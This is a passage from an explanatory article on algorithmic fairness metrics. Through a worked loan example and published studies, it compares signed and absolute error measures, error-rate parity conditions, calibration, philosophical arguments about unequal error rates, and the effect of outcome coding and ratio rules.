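Value unfairness compares signed errors, while absolute unfairness compares only their sizes. The underestimation and overestimation measures each count errors in one direction. For example, if wⱼ is the women's average signed error, max(0, −wⱼ) is the size of their average underprediction, or zero if the average prediction is too high. Yao and Huang recommend the underestimation measure where a missing recommendation does more harm than an extra one, and the overestimation measure where unwanted recommendations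 waste people's time.

Suppose there is one course, and the system predicts 0.5 points too low for women and 0.5 too high for men. Then w = −0.5 and m = 0.5, and the results are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value unfairness | Size of −0.5 − 0.5 | 1 |
| Absolute unfairness | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| Underestimation unfairness | 0.5 − 0 | 0.5 |
| Overestimation unfairness | Size of 0 − 0.5 | 0.5 |

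Absolute unfairness is zero even though the system steers women away from the course and men towards it, so a team that used only this measure would miss the problem.

The two one-sided results always add up to the value unfairness. If both groups' errors have the same sign, one of the one-sided gaps is zero and the other is the whole difference between the errors. If the signs differ, each group contributes the size of its own error. The one-sided measures therefore show how much of the value unfairness comes from underprediction and how much from overprediction.

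### The 2017 experiments

Yao and Huang tested the measures on matrix factorisation, a standard method at the time. It gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. They simulated 400 students and 300 courses. In the most unbalanced version, only a fifth of the women but four fifths of the men enjoyed science and technology subjects, and students were more likely to rate some kinds of course than others. They then retrained the system with each measure as a penalty:

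| Penalty in training | Squared error | Value | Absolute | Under-estimation | Over-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 |
| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 |
| Difference in average predictions | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.124 | 0.573 |

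The value penalty cut value unfairness by more than 60% and more than halved the squared error. The absolute penalty raised underestimation unfairness from 0.107 to 0.135, which can happen when a system closes a gap between groups by making predictions worse for the better-served group. Penalising the difference in average predictions, which does not depend on errors, made every measure in the table slightly worse.

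The results on real ratings were much weaker. Yao and Huang used the MovieLens collection of film ratings, limited to five genres with noticeable differences between women and men, which left 2,953 users and 1,006 films. The value penalty reduced value unfairness from 0.234 to 0.223, underestimation unfairness from 0.107 to 0.102 and overestimation unfairness from 0.153 to 0.148. The squared error hardly changed. (The two one-sided figures without a penalty add up to 0.260, not 0.234, so the published numbers can't all follow the printed formulas exactly.)

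Unlike a real service, Yao and Huang knew every simulated student's true preferences, including for courses the student never rated. In the film data, they could check predictions only against ratings users had chosen to give, which is a version of the selective labels problem.

### Errors that cancel inside a group

Yao and Huang use a second case to show how their first two measures differ. Predictions for women are off by 2 points in either direction, while predictions for men are within 1 point of their true preferences. Yao and Huang state that absolute unfairness is high in this case, while value unfairness may be low.

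The printed formulas can't give that result. They average each group's errors before taking any absolute value, so if half the women's predictions are 2 points too high and half are 2 points too low, w is 0. Both measures then equal the size of m. More generally, the reverse triangle inequality states that for any two numbers,

| |w| − |m| | ≤ |w − m|

For one item, absolute unfairness (the left side) can never exceed value unfairness (the right side). To get the result Yao and Huang describe, a team would have to take the absolute value of each person's error before averaging. The women's average would then be 2 and the men's at most 1.

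The order matters for one-sided measures too. Both groups in the loan example have a negative average error, so overestimation unfairness is 0 when the loan is the only item, even though the model made 12 mistaken grants. Calculating overprediction for each person before averaging gives 8/60, or 0.13, for the orange group and 4/40, or 0.10, for the blue group.

Counting person by person also has a drawback when the predictions are probabilities. Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 0.7 and 70% repay, while everyone in another has a score of 0.9 and 90% repay. Both sets of scores are right on average. But each person who repays has a score below 1, so the average underprediction is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the first group and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the second. The gap of 0.12 comes from a difference in how uncertain the outcomes are, not from bias in the scores.

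A compromise is to average over people who are alike, so that opposite errors in different kinds of people don't cancel out. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, do this with "pockets". They train a large set of decision trees to predict the outcome and put people in the same pocket if many of the trees sort them together. In each pocket they calculate the average signed error and the difference in mean residuals between groups. They form the pockets on one part of the data and test them on another, skipping any pocket with fewer than 100 people in either group.

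They tried the method on public synthetic data from a well-known study of an algorithm that selects patients for extra care. As with insurance payments, a high prediction is favourable because it brings help. After converting the algorithm's score into a prediction of illness, they detected no overall error. But the predictions were too low for the sickest subgroup, about a third of the data, and too high elsewhere.

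Comparing errors within pockets also separates two explanations for a gap between groups. Suppose a model underpredicts illness by 0.10 for everyone in the sickest pocket and is right on average in the others. If half of Black patients and a fifth of white patients are in that pocket, the groups' average errors are −0.05 and −0.02, although similar patients get similar predictions. The remedy would be to improve the model for very sick people, but that wouldn't be enough if the model underpredicted illness more for Black patients than for white patients in the same pocket. Modenesi and colleagues found both patterns in the care data.

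In 15 of 17 simulations with an error added for one group, the tree-based method located the error better than the strongest alternative. It was worse at finding errors unrelated to the outcome, because the trees have no basis for separating the affected people from others. Overprediction and underprediction can also still cancel out within a subgroup.

### Which group loses?

All four of Yao and Huang's formulas take the absolute value of a difference between women's and men's errors, so swapping the two groups' errors doesn't change the results. In their simulation without a penalty, overestimation unfairness was five times as large as underestimation unfairness. Most of the gap therefore came from predictions that were too high, but the metrics don't show whether those predictions were for women or men.

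Farnadi, Kouki and colleagues (2018), in *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System*, used the same measures to compare their film recommender with Yao and Huang's. They write that most versions of their system were better at not underestimating women's ratings, while Yao and Huang's were better at not overestimating them. Their results table shows the opposite. Underestimation unfairness was between 0.177 and 0.210 for those versions and between 0.139 and 0.145 for Yao and Huang's, while Farnadi and colleagues' system did better on overestimation. Neither column could support a claim about women in particular, since a high underestimation figure, for example, might mean that the system underestimated men's ratings.

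They also add a fifth measure, "balance unfairness", which is the average of the two one-sided measures. Because the one-sided measures add up to value unfairness, balance unfairness is half of value unfairness.

Taking the size of each difference prevents differences in opposite directions from canceling out. If the system underestimates women's interest in physics and men's interest in nursing by the same amount, the signed differences for the two courses add up to zero. A team can keep track of both size and direction by adding up the differences separately for items on which women do worse and items on which men do worse.

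Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, argue that an audit has to identify which group a model favours. They take the signed difference in average predictions, not errors, for every ordered pair of groups and report the largest. This number can't be negative, because each pair appears in both orders, so readers can tell the direction only if the auditor also reports which ordered pair produced it.

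### High predictions for everyone

A recommender that predicts five stars for every user and every film has an underestimation unfairness of zero, since no prediction can be too low. Its other unfairness scores can also be low. Women in the MovieLens data gave romance films an average of 3.64 stars, and men gave them 3.55. If romance were a single item, the constant prediction would be 1.36 too high for women and 1.45 too high for men, so value, absolute and overestimation unfairness would all be 0.09. The recommender would still be useless, because it would predict the same rating for films a user would love and films they would hate.

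Lending has the same loophole. A model that predicts repayment for every applicant has no underpredictions in either group, but the bank would lend to all 40 people in the example who would default. Also measuring overestimation unfairness reveals this only if the average overprediction differs between the groups. Here the averages would be 20/60 and 20/40, a gap of 0.17, but the gap would be zero if the groups had equal base rates.

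As with wrongful denial rates, the gap should be reported with each group's own figure. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) recommends reporting both, using outcomes the model has not seen. For the loans, that means publishing −0.20 and −0.07 as well as −0.13. The paper also recommends keeping a model that predicts each group well and putting fairness requirements into the decision rule, with a minimum outcome for each group.

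*The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) reports that some other measures for recommender systems are mathematically flawed, and that some produce scores in such a narrow range that an unfair system can look extremely fair. Working through a few extreme cases by hand, such as five stars for everyone, is an easy way to find such faults before using a measure.

### Keeping the sign in an audit

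*RISE* (Chen and Grant, 2026) presents a tool that calculates signed errors by subtracting the outcome from each predicted probability, sorts them from most negative to most positive, and draws a curve for each group. The curves show whether one group has more large underpredictions, which an average would hide.

The tool also produces summary scores, which again use absolute values. One is 1 minus half the distance between the groups' median errors, so a perfect score is 1. Like Yao and Huang's measures, it is the same whichever group is worse off. In a demonstration on driving images, a model with 49% accuracy scored 0.960, the highest of the three models tested. The other two were at least 96% accurate and scored 0.942 and 0.933.

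The median error is also a poor guide to bias in predicted probabilities. Suppose one group has ten people with a score of 0.7, seven of whom repay, and another has ten people with a score of 0.3, three of whom repay. Both groups' scores are right on average, but the median error is −0.3 in the first group, because most people repay, and +0.3 in the second, because most default. The summary score would be 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7, which wrongly suggests bias.

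In *Error Parity Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) let auditors choose among several definitions of error. But they think absolute differences, which ignore the sign of the error, would rarely be relevant in practice, because predicting too much and predicting too little usually have different consequences. If a model sets credit limits and its average error is positive for men and negative for women, men are getting more credit than they should and women less, yet the two groups might have the same average absolute error.

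Gursoy and Kakadiaris also object to comparing only average errors. Two groups can have the same average error even if one group's predictions are far more scattered, which gives some of its members far too much credit at the expense of others. They therefore test whether the whole distribution of errors differs between groups. If it does, they compare the average, spread, skew and number of extreme errors.

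They applied this to 2021 forecasts of new COVID-19 cases in American counties. They compared counties where the share of non-Hispanic white residents was above the national figure with all other counties. The combined forecast was 10% too low on average in the whiter counties and 6% too low in the rest. A model from Facebook was 30% too low in the whiter counties and 16% too low in the rest.

The sign shows that the forecasts underestimated cases more in the whiter counties, but not whether this hurt the people who lived there. Gursoy and Kakadiaris point out that a low forecast could mean fewer medical resources or looser restrictions. Whether a low forecast was favourable therefore depends on which of these mattered more to the person judging it.

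The test can also class a model as unfair over a trivial difference, because with enough data even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. It classed all five forecasting models as unfair on the basis of significant differences, but each model had at least 44,000 forecasts. Gursoy and Kakadiaris describe most of the differences in spread as small and possibly inconsequential. An auditor still has to decide how large an error must be before it affects anyone. For a loan, that depends on how close the applicant is to the bank's threshold.

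## Counting wrongful denials in yes-or-no decisions

Once a bank applies its threshold, every score becomes a yes or a no, and the size of an error stops mattering. An applicant who scores just below the threshold goes without the loan, and so does one who scores far below it. A team can then only count the errors of each kind, and the result depends on which people it divides the count by. These are the main measures for the loan example, with names from Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, where they have one:

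| Measure | Usual name if repaying is 1 | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial rate: share of those who would repay whom the model rejects | False negative rate | 12/40 = 0.30 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Mistaken grant rate: share of those who would default whom the model approves | False positive rate | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Share of the denied who would have repaid | False omission rate | 12/24 = 0.50 | 12/28 = 0.43 |
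| Share of the approved who repay | Positive predictive value | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Predicted repayers divided by actual repayers | None | 36/40 = 0.90 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Overall error | Error rate | 20/60 = 0.33 | 16/40 = 0.40 |

The ratio of predicted to actual repayers mixes wrongful denials with mistaken grants. The model correctly identifies 8 of the 20 blue applicants who would repay. Those 8 alone would give a ratio of 0.40, but the model's 4 mistaken grants raise it to 0.60.

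The denominators are easy to get wrong. Garg and colleagues swap the two groups' mistaken grant rates in their text, although their table of counts is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of people predicted to have a trait who don't have it, which is a different measure. For the loans, that definition would give 8/36, or 0.22, for the orange group and 4/12, or 0.33, for the blue group, making the blue group's figure higher even though its mistaken grant rate is half the orange group's.

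### Why two counts of wrongful denials disagree

Each group has 12 wrongful denials, but the two measures divide that number by different totals and disagree about which group is worse off. The wrongful denial rate divides it by the number of applicants in the group who would repay. The blue group has half as many of these applicants, so its rate is twice as high. The second measure divides the 12 wrongful denials by the number of applicants the model rejects, which gives the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. This share is slightly higher for the orange group because the model rejects slightly fewer orange applicants.

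The blue group's lower base rate explains the disagreement. If the model rejected the same shares of blue applicants as orange ones, 30% of those who would repay and 60% of those who would default, it would reject 6 good blue borrowers and 12 bad ones. A third of the rejected blue applicants would then have repaid, compared with half of the rejected orange ones. The model actually rejects a larger share of good blue borrowers than that, which raises the figure from 0.33 to 0.43, still below the orange group's 0.50.

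The same thing can happen with the people who get the favourable decision. *Appearing unfair in the wrong direction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a company with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The first group has 500 good applicants and the second has 200. The company rejects 15% of the good applicants from the first group and 30% from the second. But 46% of its hires from the second group turn out badly, compared with 23% from the first. A customer who sees only the hires would think that the second group was hired more easily, even though its good applicants were twice as likely to be rejected.

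The post favors judging fairness from the applicants' view, except when every bad hire would damage the whole group's reputation. The applicants' view seems right for measuring harm to good borrowers. But a rejected applicant who doesn't know whether they would have repaid might reasonably ask how often the bank's rejections are mistakes, and the wrongful denial rate doesn't measure that.

### Equal opportunity and related metrics

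Several well-known fairness metrics require one or more of these rates to be equal between groups. With repaying coded as 1, they work as follows:

| Metric | What must be equal | Errors it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Wrongful denial rate | Wrongful denials |
| Predictive equality | Mistaken grant rate | Mistaken grants |
| Equalised odds | Both rates, each compared separately | Both kinds |
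| Treatment equality | Wrongful denials divided by mistaken grants | The balance between the two kinds |
| Balance for the positive class | Average score of people who would repay | Scores that are too low |
| Balance for the negative class | Average score of people who would default | Scores that are too high |

The loan model fails equal opportunity because the blue group has the higher wrongful denial rate. It also fails predictive equality because the blue group has the lower wrongful approval rate. Equalised odds requires both, so the model fails that too. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that even a process that satisfies equalised odds can produce very unequal results. An employer could meet the requirement while making eight offers to men and one to a woman, and might keep the workforce mostly male for years.

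Treatment equality, a term from Berk and colleagues, compares groups by their ratio of wrongful denials to mistaken grants. The orange group has 12 wrongful denials and 8 mistaken grants, a ratio of 1.5, and the blue group has 12 and 4, a ratio of 3. The ratio shows how a group's errors divide between the two kinds but not how common they are. If the model made half as many errors of each kind for the blue group, the group's ratio would still be 3.

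Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proposed the two balance conditions for scores. A person who would repay has an outcome of 1, so their score can be too low but never too high. If, among borrowers who would repay, the average score is 0.7 for orange borrowers and 0.5 for blue borrowers, the scores are too low by 0.3 and 0.5 on average. Balance for the positive class therefore compares underprediction among people who would repay. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the two balance conditions together are the same as equalised odds.

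With other scores, balance doesn't guarantee equal wrongful denial rates. Suppose ten good blue borrowers all score 0.7, while five good orange borrowers score 0.9 and five score 0.5. Both groups average 0.7. But if the threshold is 0.6, the bank rejects none of the good blue borrowers and half of the good orange ones.

### Chouldechova's identity

A bank might also want the same share of approved applicants to repay in both groups. This share is called the predictive value. To explain a dispute about the COMPAS risk tool, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that shows how the predictive value constrains the error rates.

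Let b be a group's base rate, w its wrongful denial rate, g its mistaken grant rate and v its predictive value. As a share of the whole group, b(1 − w) are approved applicants who repay, and (1 − b)g are approved applicants who default. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is also (1 − v)/v. Therefore:

(1 − v) / v = (1 − b)g / [b(1 − w)]

Solving for g gives the identity:

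g = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − w)

This is 2 × 2/7 × 0.7 = 0.4 for the orange group and 1 × 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the blue group, both of which match the table.

The term b/(1 − b) is the odds of repaying, which are 2 to 1 in the orange group and 1 to 1 in the blue group. If the groups have the same predictive value and the same wrongful denial rate, the orange group's mistaken grant rate has to be twice as high. Here are two invented sets of approvals, both with a predictive value of 0.70 in each group:

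| | Equal wrongful denial rates | Equal mistaken grant rates |
|---|---|---|
| Orange applicants approved | 28 repay, 12 default | 14 repay, 6 default |
| Blue applicants approved | 14 repay, 6 default | 14 repay, 6 default |
| Wrongful denial rates (orange, blue) | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.30 |
| Mistaken grant rates (orange, blue) | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |

All three can be equal only if the bank approves nobody who defaults, because the mistaken grant rate is then zero in both groups.

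Equal predictive value is therefore compatible with equal opportunity. A bank that cares only about wrongful denials can have both if it accepts different rates of mistaken grants between groups. This no longer holds if a rejection must also be equally likely to be correct in both groups. In that case, as Berk and colleagues explain, equal error rates require either equal base rates or perfect predictions.

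To see why, imagine that the bank replaces its model with one that gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.4. The scores are calibrated within groups, which means that 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay in each group, and 40% of those with a score of 0.4. The bank lends to everyone with the higher score:

| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.8, approved | 40 people, 32 would repay | 10 people, 8 would repay |
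| Score of 0.4, rejected | 20 people, 8 would repay | 30 people, 12 would repay |
| Wrongful denial rate | 8/40 = 0.20 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Mistaken grant rate | 8/20 = 0.40 | 2/20 = 0.10 |

The base rates are the same as before. Neither score is too high or too low for either group, and the bank applies one threshold to everyone, yet it rejects good blue borrowers three times as often as good orange ones.

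Average signed errors conflict with equalised odds in a similar way. For yes-or-no predictions, a group's average signed error is (1 − b)g − bw, which equals g − b(w + g). If w and g are the same in both groups but b differs, the averages must differ too, unless the model makes no errors. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that equalised odds conflicts with base rate tracking except in trivial cases. Base rate tracking requires each group's average score to mirror its base rate, which is a weaker condition than calibration. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes another condition, called Spanning, which also follows from calibration but is compatible with equalised odds.

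### How the spread of risk changes error rates

The two-score bank has a higher wrongful denial rate for the blue group because most blue applicants score below its threshold. This pattern is common. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, considers scores where a higher score means a higher chance of the outcome and the same score means the same chance in both groups. Camp also assumes that the higher the score, the more common it is in one group relative to the other, and cites evidence that models of loan repayment, reoffending, police searches and law school admissions meet this last condition.

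Under these conditions, the group with the lower base rate has a higher wrongful denial rate and a lower mistaken grant rate at every shared threshold that approves some people and rejects others. Camp also proves a minimum size for the gaps. With the base rates in the loan example, either the blue group's wrongful denial rate must be at least 1.33 times the orange group's, or the orange group's mistaken grant rate must be at least 1.5 times the blue group's, whatever the threshold.

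Error rates can also change even when decisions near the threshold stay the same. Suppose 20 more blue applicants, all certain to repay, apply to the two-score bank and get loans. The bank still wrongly rejects the same 12 people, but there are now 40 blue applicants who would repay instead of 20, so the wrongful denial rate falls from 60% to 30%. Statisticians call this infra-marginality, because the rate depends on people far from the margin, which here is the bank's decision threshold.

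Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude that gaps in error rates are a poor test of discrimination. They generally favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone. They accept that different thresholds may sometimes be better, for example to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

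Discrimination can even reduce the gap in wrongful denial rates. Camp describes an imaginary county where police arrest Black residents for minor offences far more often than they arrest white residents. These arrests add many low-risk people to the pool of Black defendants. A risk tool would correctly recommend release for most of these people, so the wrongful denial rate for Black defendants falls.

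Equalizing wrongful denial rates would also be expensive for the two-score bank. To reduce the blue group's rate to 20%, it would have to approve 8 more good borrowers from the 30 blue applicants with a score of 0.4. It can't tell which of them would repay, so it would have to approve about 20 of them at random, and 12 of those would default. These extra loans would lose 4,000 at the earlier figures of 100 gained on a good loan and 400 lost on a bad one. The bank would still reject all 20 orange applicants with the same score.

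### Long's argument that unequal rates are not unfair in themselves

The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that a gap in false positive rates isn't a form of unfairness. Long codes re-arrest as 1, so the false positive rate is the wrongful denial rate. Long thinks similar arguments apply to the false negative rate.

On Long's account, a fair procedure uses thresholds that give proper weight to the interests of everyone who might suffer from a mistake. If errors are equally harmful in both groups, the threshold should be the same. If detention does more harm to Black defendants, a court may need a higher threshold for detaining them. Neither judgement depends on the groups' base rates, but equal error rates require a court or bank to adjust its thresholds because base rates differ.

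Calibration matters because when the same score means different levels of risk for different groups, a single cutoff score sets a different risk threshold for each group. Long imagines a tool on which a score of 8 means an 80% chance of re-arrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with that score would be detaining Black defendants on weaker evidence.

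Long's main example is a lecturer who grades papers from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The lecturer gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them by mistake, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. The wrongful denial rate is 2/20, or 10%, in section 1 and 4/10, or 40%, in section 2.

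Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section, since a B has the same 20% chance of being wrong in either one. If the lecturer had graded section 1 more harshly, so that 3 of its 12 Bs were mistakes, Filbert would be better off in section 2, even though its wrongful denial rate would still be higher. Long generalises this into an argument:

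1. A higher wrongful denial rate doesn't give members of a group a reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. If a difference gives them no such reason, they can't complain that it makes the procedure unfair to them.
3. If no member of the group can make that complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Long also argues that requiring equal error rates can lead to absurd recommendations. Suppose a programme gives cash to people at high risk of re-arrest. Black defendants have the higher re-arrest rate in the data Long uses, so equalising false positive rates would mean raising the threshold for them, and fewer of them would get the money.

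The problem remains if we count wrongful denials instead of false positives. A defender of the wrongful denial rate could object that Long has picked the wrong error, because a false positive here is someone who gets the cash by mistake. But the wrongful denials would be high-risk people who get no cash, and the tool misses a larger share of them among white defendants. Equalising that rate would again mean giving cash to fewer Black defendants or more white ones.

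Long suggests that equal rates seem fair because people are thinking of a lottery. If 150 people are all qualified for a trip but there is room for only 120, everyone should have the same one-in-five chance of missing out, whether they are a man or a woman. A bank, however, doesn't know which applicants are qualified and has to act on its best estimate for each one.

Long accepts that wrongful denial rates can matter indirectly. A high rate of needless detention could harm a whole community, and each extra case might do more damage than the last. That harm, rather than the gap in rates between groups, would justify a higher threshold for detaining people from that community.

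### Replies to Long

Some replies focus on the decision-maker's attitude. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive value is about what to believe about a person, whereas fairness is usually about how to treat them. A court that cared less about needless detention when the defendant was Black would be acting unfairly, and a different ratio of errors for Black defendants might be a sign of this. Babic and Johnson King (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, similarly treat fairness as a matter of how much the decision-maker cares about people from each group.

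The ratio of errors is weak evidence of such attitudes. The two-score bank's errors have a ratio of 8 to 8 for the orange group and 12 to 2 for the blue group, even though it uses the same threshold for both and so gives the errors the same weight. Hellman recognises this problem and treats an unequal ratio as only a sign of possible unfairness.

People sometimes have a reason to prefer the other group. Filbert has no such reason only if his paper would have received the same grade in section 1, which depends on how the lecturer grades. Suppose a credit check passes 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, whichever group they belong to. In the orange group, 32 good borrowers and 4 bad ones pass, so 89% of those who pass would repay. In the blue group, 16 good borrowers and 4 bad ones pass, so 80% of those who pass would repay.

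Suppose the bank needs a repayment probability above 84%, as in the earlier example with an alternative investment. If it calculates these probabilities accurately for each group, it will lend to every orange applicant who passes and to no blue applicants. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, so this policy meets Long's main requirements. But a blue applicant who passes has reason to wish they were orange, because an orange applicant with the same result gets a loan.

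Long's first premise is therefore false in this case. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, give conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, which concerns whether people would prefer the treatment another group gets. This doesn't prove that unequal rates are unfair, since having a reason to prefer another group's treatment isn't always grounds for a complaint. Long could also say that the blue applicant is really objecting to the use of group membership. But that objection is awkward for anyone who requires calibration, because calibrated scores sometimes depend on group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend using gender in risk scores because women are less likely to commit violent crimes than men with similar records, so a gender-neutral score can overstate women's risk.

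Not everyone agrees that fairness requires calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary decisions such as hiring. He finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another objection from Hu, who points out that a score can mean the same thing for women and men, or for Black and white people, without meaning the same thing for every other group they belong to.

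The reply most useful in practice concerns the evidence behind the scores. The encyclopedia describes Grant's idea of "evidentiary unfairness", which arises when people from disadvantaged groups can't easily show that they are good risks. A reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood may look much like an unreliable one on paper. Under a test Lazar and Stone add, this makes a model unfair if the developer could make it more accurate for the disadvantaged group without making it unreasonably worse for others.

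Calibration can't reveal this problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a bank could discriminate by scoring people only on their neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. As long as people from both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank would reject creditworthy applicants who live in risky areas.

Suppose the two-score bank gives 30 blue applicants a score of 0.4 because it lacks the data to tell them apart. Income data might divide them into 10 people with an 80% chance of repaying and 20 with a 20% chance. The bank could then lend to the 10 safer applicants, 8 of whom would repay. Wrongful denials in the blue group would fall from 12 to 4, and the wrongful denial rate would fall from 60% to 20%, the same as the orange group's. Mistaken grants would rise from 2 to 4. Achieving the same reduction in wrongful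 denials by choosing at random from the 30 would raise mistaken grants to 14. The scores would be calibrated before and after the change, so only the wrongful denial rate would have given the bank a reason to look for better data.

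## How the choice of favourable outcome changes the metric

Fairness software usually reports a false negative rate and a false positive rate. Which of them counts wrongful loan denials depends on whether the analyst coded the favourable outcome as 1 or 0. The coding doesn't affect who gets a loan, but it changes what several fairness metrics measure, and sometimes which group seems worse off.

### Swapping 0 and 1

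Suppose the bank codes defaulting as 1 and repaying as 0. A wrongful denial then becomes a false positive instead of a false negative, as it is in the bail case when re-arrest is 1. The other three cells of the confusion table change names in the same way, with these results for the loan example:

| Measure | Repaying is 1 (orange, blue) | Defaulting is 1 (orange, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.20 |
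| False positive rate | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.60 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.78, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.57 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.50, 0.57 | 0.78, 0.67 |
| Share predicted to be 1 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.70 |
| Average signed error | −0.07, −0.20 | +0.07, +0.20 |
| F1 score | 0.74, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 0.67, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.60 |

Reversing which outcome is coded as 1 swaps the two error rates and the two predictive values. Equal opportunity compares false negative rates. With repaying as 1, these are rates of wrongful denial, and the blue group's is 30 points higher. With defaulting as 1, they are rates of mistaken grants, which predictive equality compared before the swap, and the orange group's is 20 points higher. Predictive parity likewise becomes a condition on what were negative predictive values before the swap, for which Makhlouf and colleagues coined the name "negative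 predictive parity".

For scores, swapping the favourable outcome turns a prediction p into 1 − p and an outcome y into 1 − y. The error changes sign, because (1 − p) − (1 − y) = −(p − y). Yao and Huang's underestimation unfairness, 0.13 for the loans, therefore becomes overestimation unfairness, and their value unfairness stays the same.

Accuracy doesn't change when the favourable outcome is switched, because a correct prediction is correct under either coding. Equalised odds doesn't change either, because it requires both error rates to be equal across groups. A calibrated score also stays calibrated. If 80% of people with a repayment score of 0.8 repay, the other 20% default, which matches their default score of 0.2. If two groups' approval rates differ by 30 points, their denial rates also differ by 30 points.

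Which group has the higher F1 score can depend on which outcome is coded as 1. The score combines the positive predictive value with the share of actual positives that the model finds, and ignores correct predictions of 0. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) recommends comparing F1 scores between groups when one outcome is much more common than the other. In the loan example, the model has a higher F1 score for the orange group when repaying is coded as 1, and for the blue group when defaulting is coded as 1. A team that compares F1 scores therefore has to say which outcome it coded as 1 for the comparison to be meaningful.

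### Ratios and the four-fifths rule

Swapping which outcome counts as favourable can change the ratio of two groups' rates, but not the size of the difference between them. Suppose a lender approves 90% of men and 80% of women. The ratio of approval rates is 80/90, or 0.89. Analysts often compare such ratios with 0.80, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" of US employment law, and this lender would pass. But it denies loans to 10% of men and 20% of women, and dividing the lower denial rate by the higher gives 0.50, which fails.

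The ratio of the two groups' approval rates is closer to 1 than the ratio of their denial rates whenever the approval rates add up to more than 100%. Counting approvals is therefore more lenient than counting denials where most people succeed, and stricter where most people fail. A grant programme that funds 10% of men and 5% of women has a ratio of 0.50 for awards but 0.95 for rejections.

*Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) says that the choice between differences and ratios has "modest consequences" when there are only two groups, compared with the choices that arise with many groups. In the paper's test on income data, each of seven models was the fairest on at least one summary measure. But even with two groups, a ranking based on ratios can reverse when denials are compared instead of approvals. For example, a second lender might approve 50% of men and 42% of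 women. Its approval ratio is 0.84, so it looks less fair than the first lender. Its denial ratio is 50/58, or 0.86, so it looks much fairer.

Error rates have the same problem. If a bank wrongly denies 5% of good borrowers in one group and 15% in another, the second rate is three times the first. The bank approves the other 95% and 85%, a ratio of 0.89. Barr and colleagues define equal opportunity as the ratio of these approval rates. The Aequitas audit toolkit (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) lets users accept any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, including a ratio of false negative rates, which here are the rates of wrongful denial. Within that range, the bank would pass if users compared approval rates but fail if they compared false negative rates.

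According to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, failing the legal rule is only initial evidence of discrimination, which a court would then examine, and the rule "has no validity" outside US federal employment law. Makhlouf et al. and Barr et al. both describe it as a 20% limit on the difference between acceptance rates, which a reader could take to mean 20 percentage points. Acceptance rates of 20% and 10% would satisfy that limit, although their ratio is 0.50. This ambiguity is another reason to publish each group's acceptance rate.

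### What the guides recommend

Several guides turn the choice of metric into a series of questions. Saleiro and colleagues drew up a "fairness tree" after data scientists and policymakers who had tried Aequitas complained that they couldn't connect its many metrics to their own problems. The paper's main distinction is between punitive interventions, such as a housing inspection that can end in fines, and assistive ones, such as help for people at risk of homelessness. In both cases, a prediction of 1 means that the model selects someone for the intervention. For punitive interventions, Saleiro and colleagues recommend the false positive rate, the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) or both. For assistive ones, they recommend the false negative rate, the false omission rate or both.

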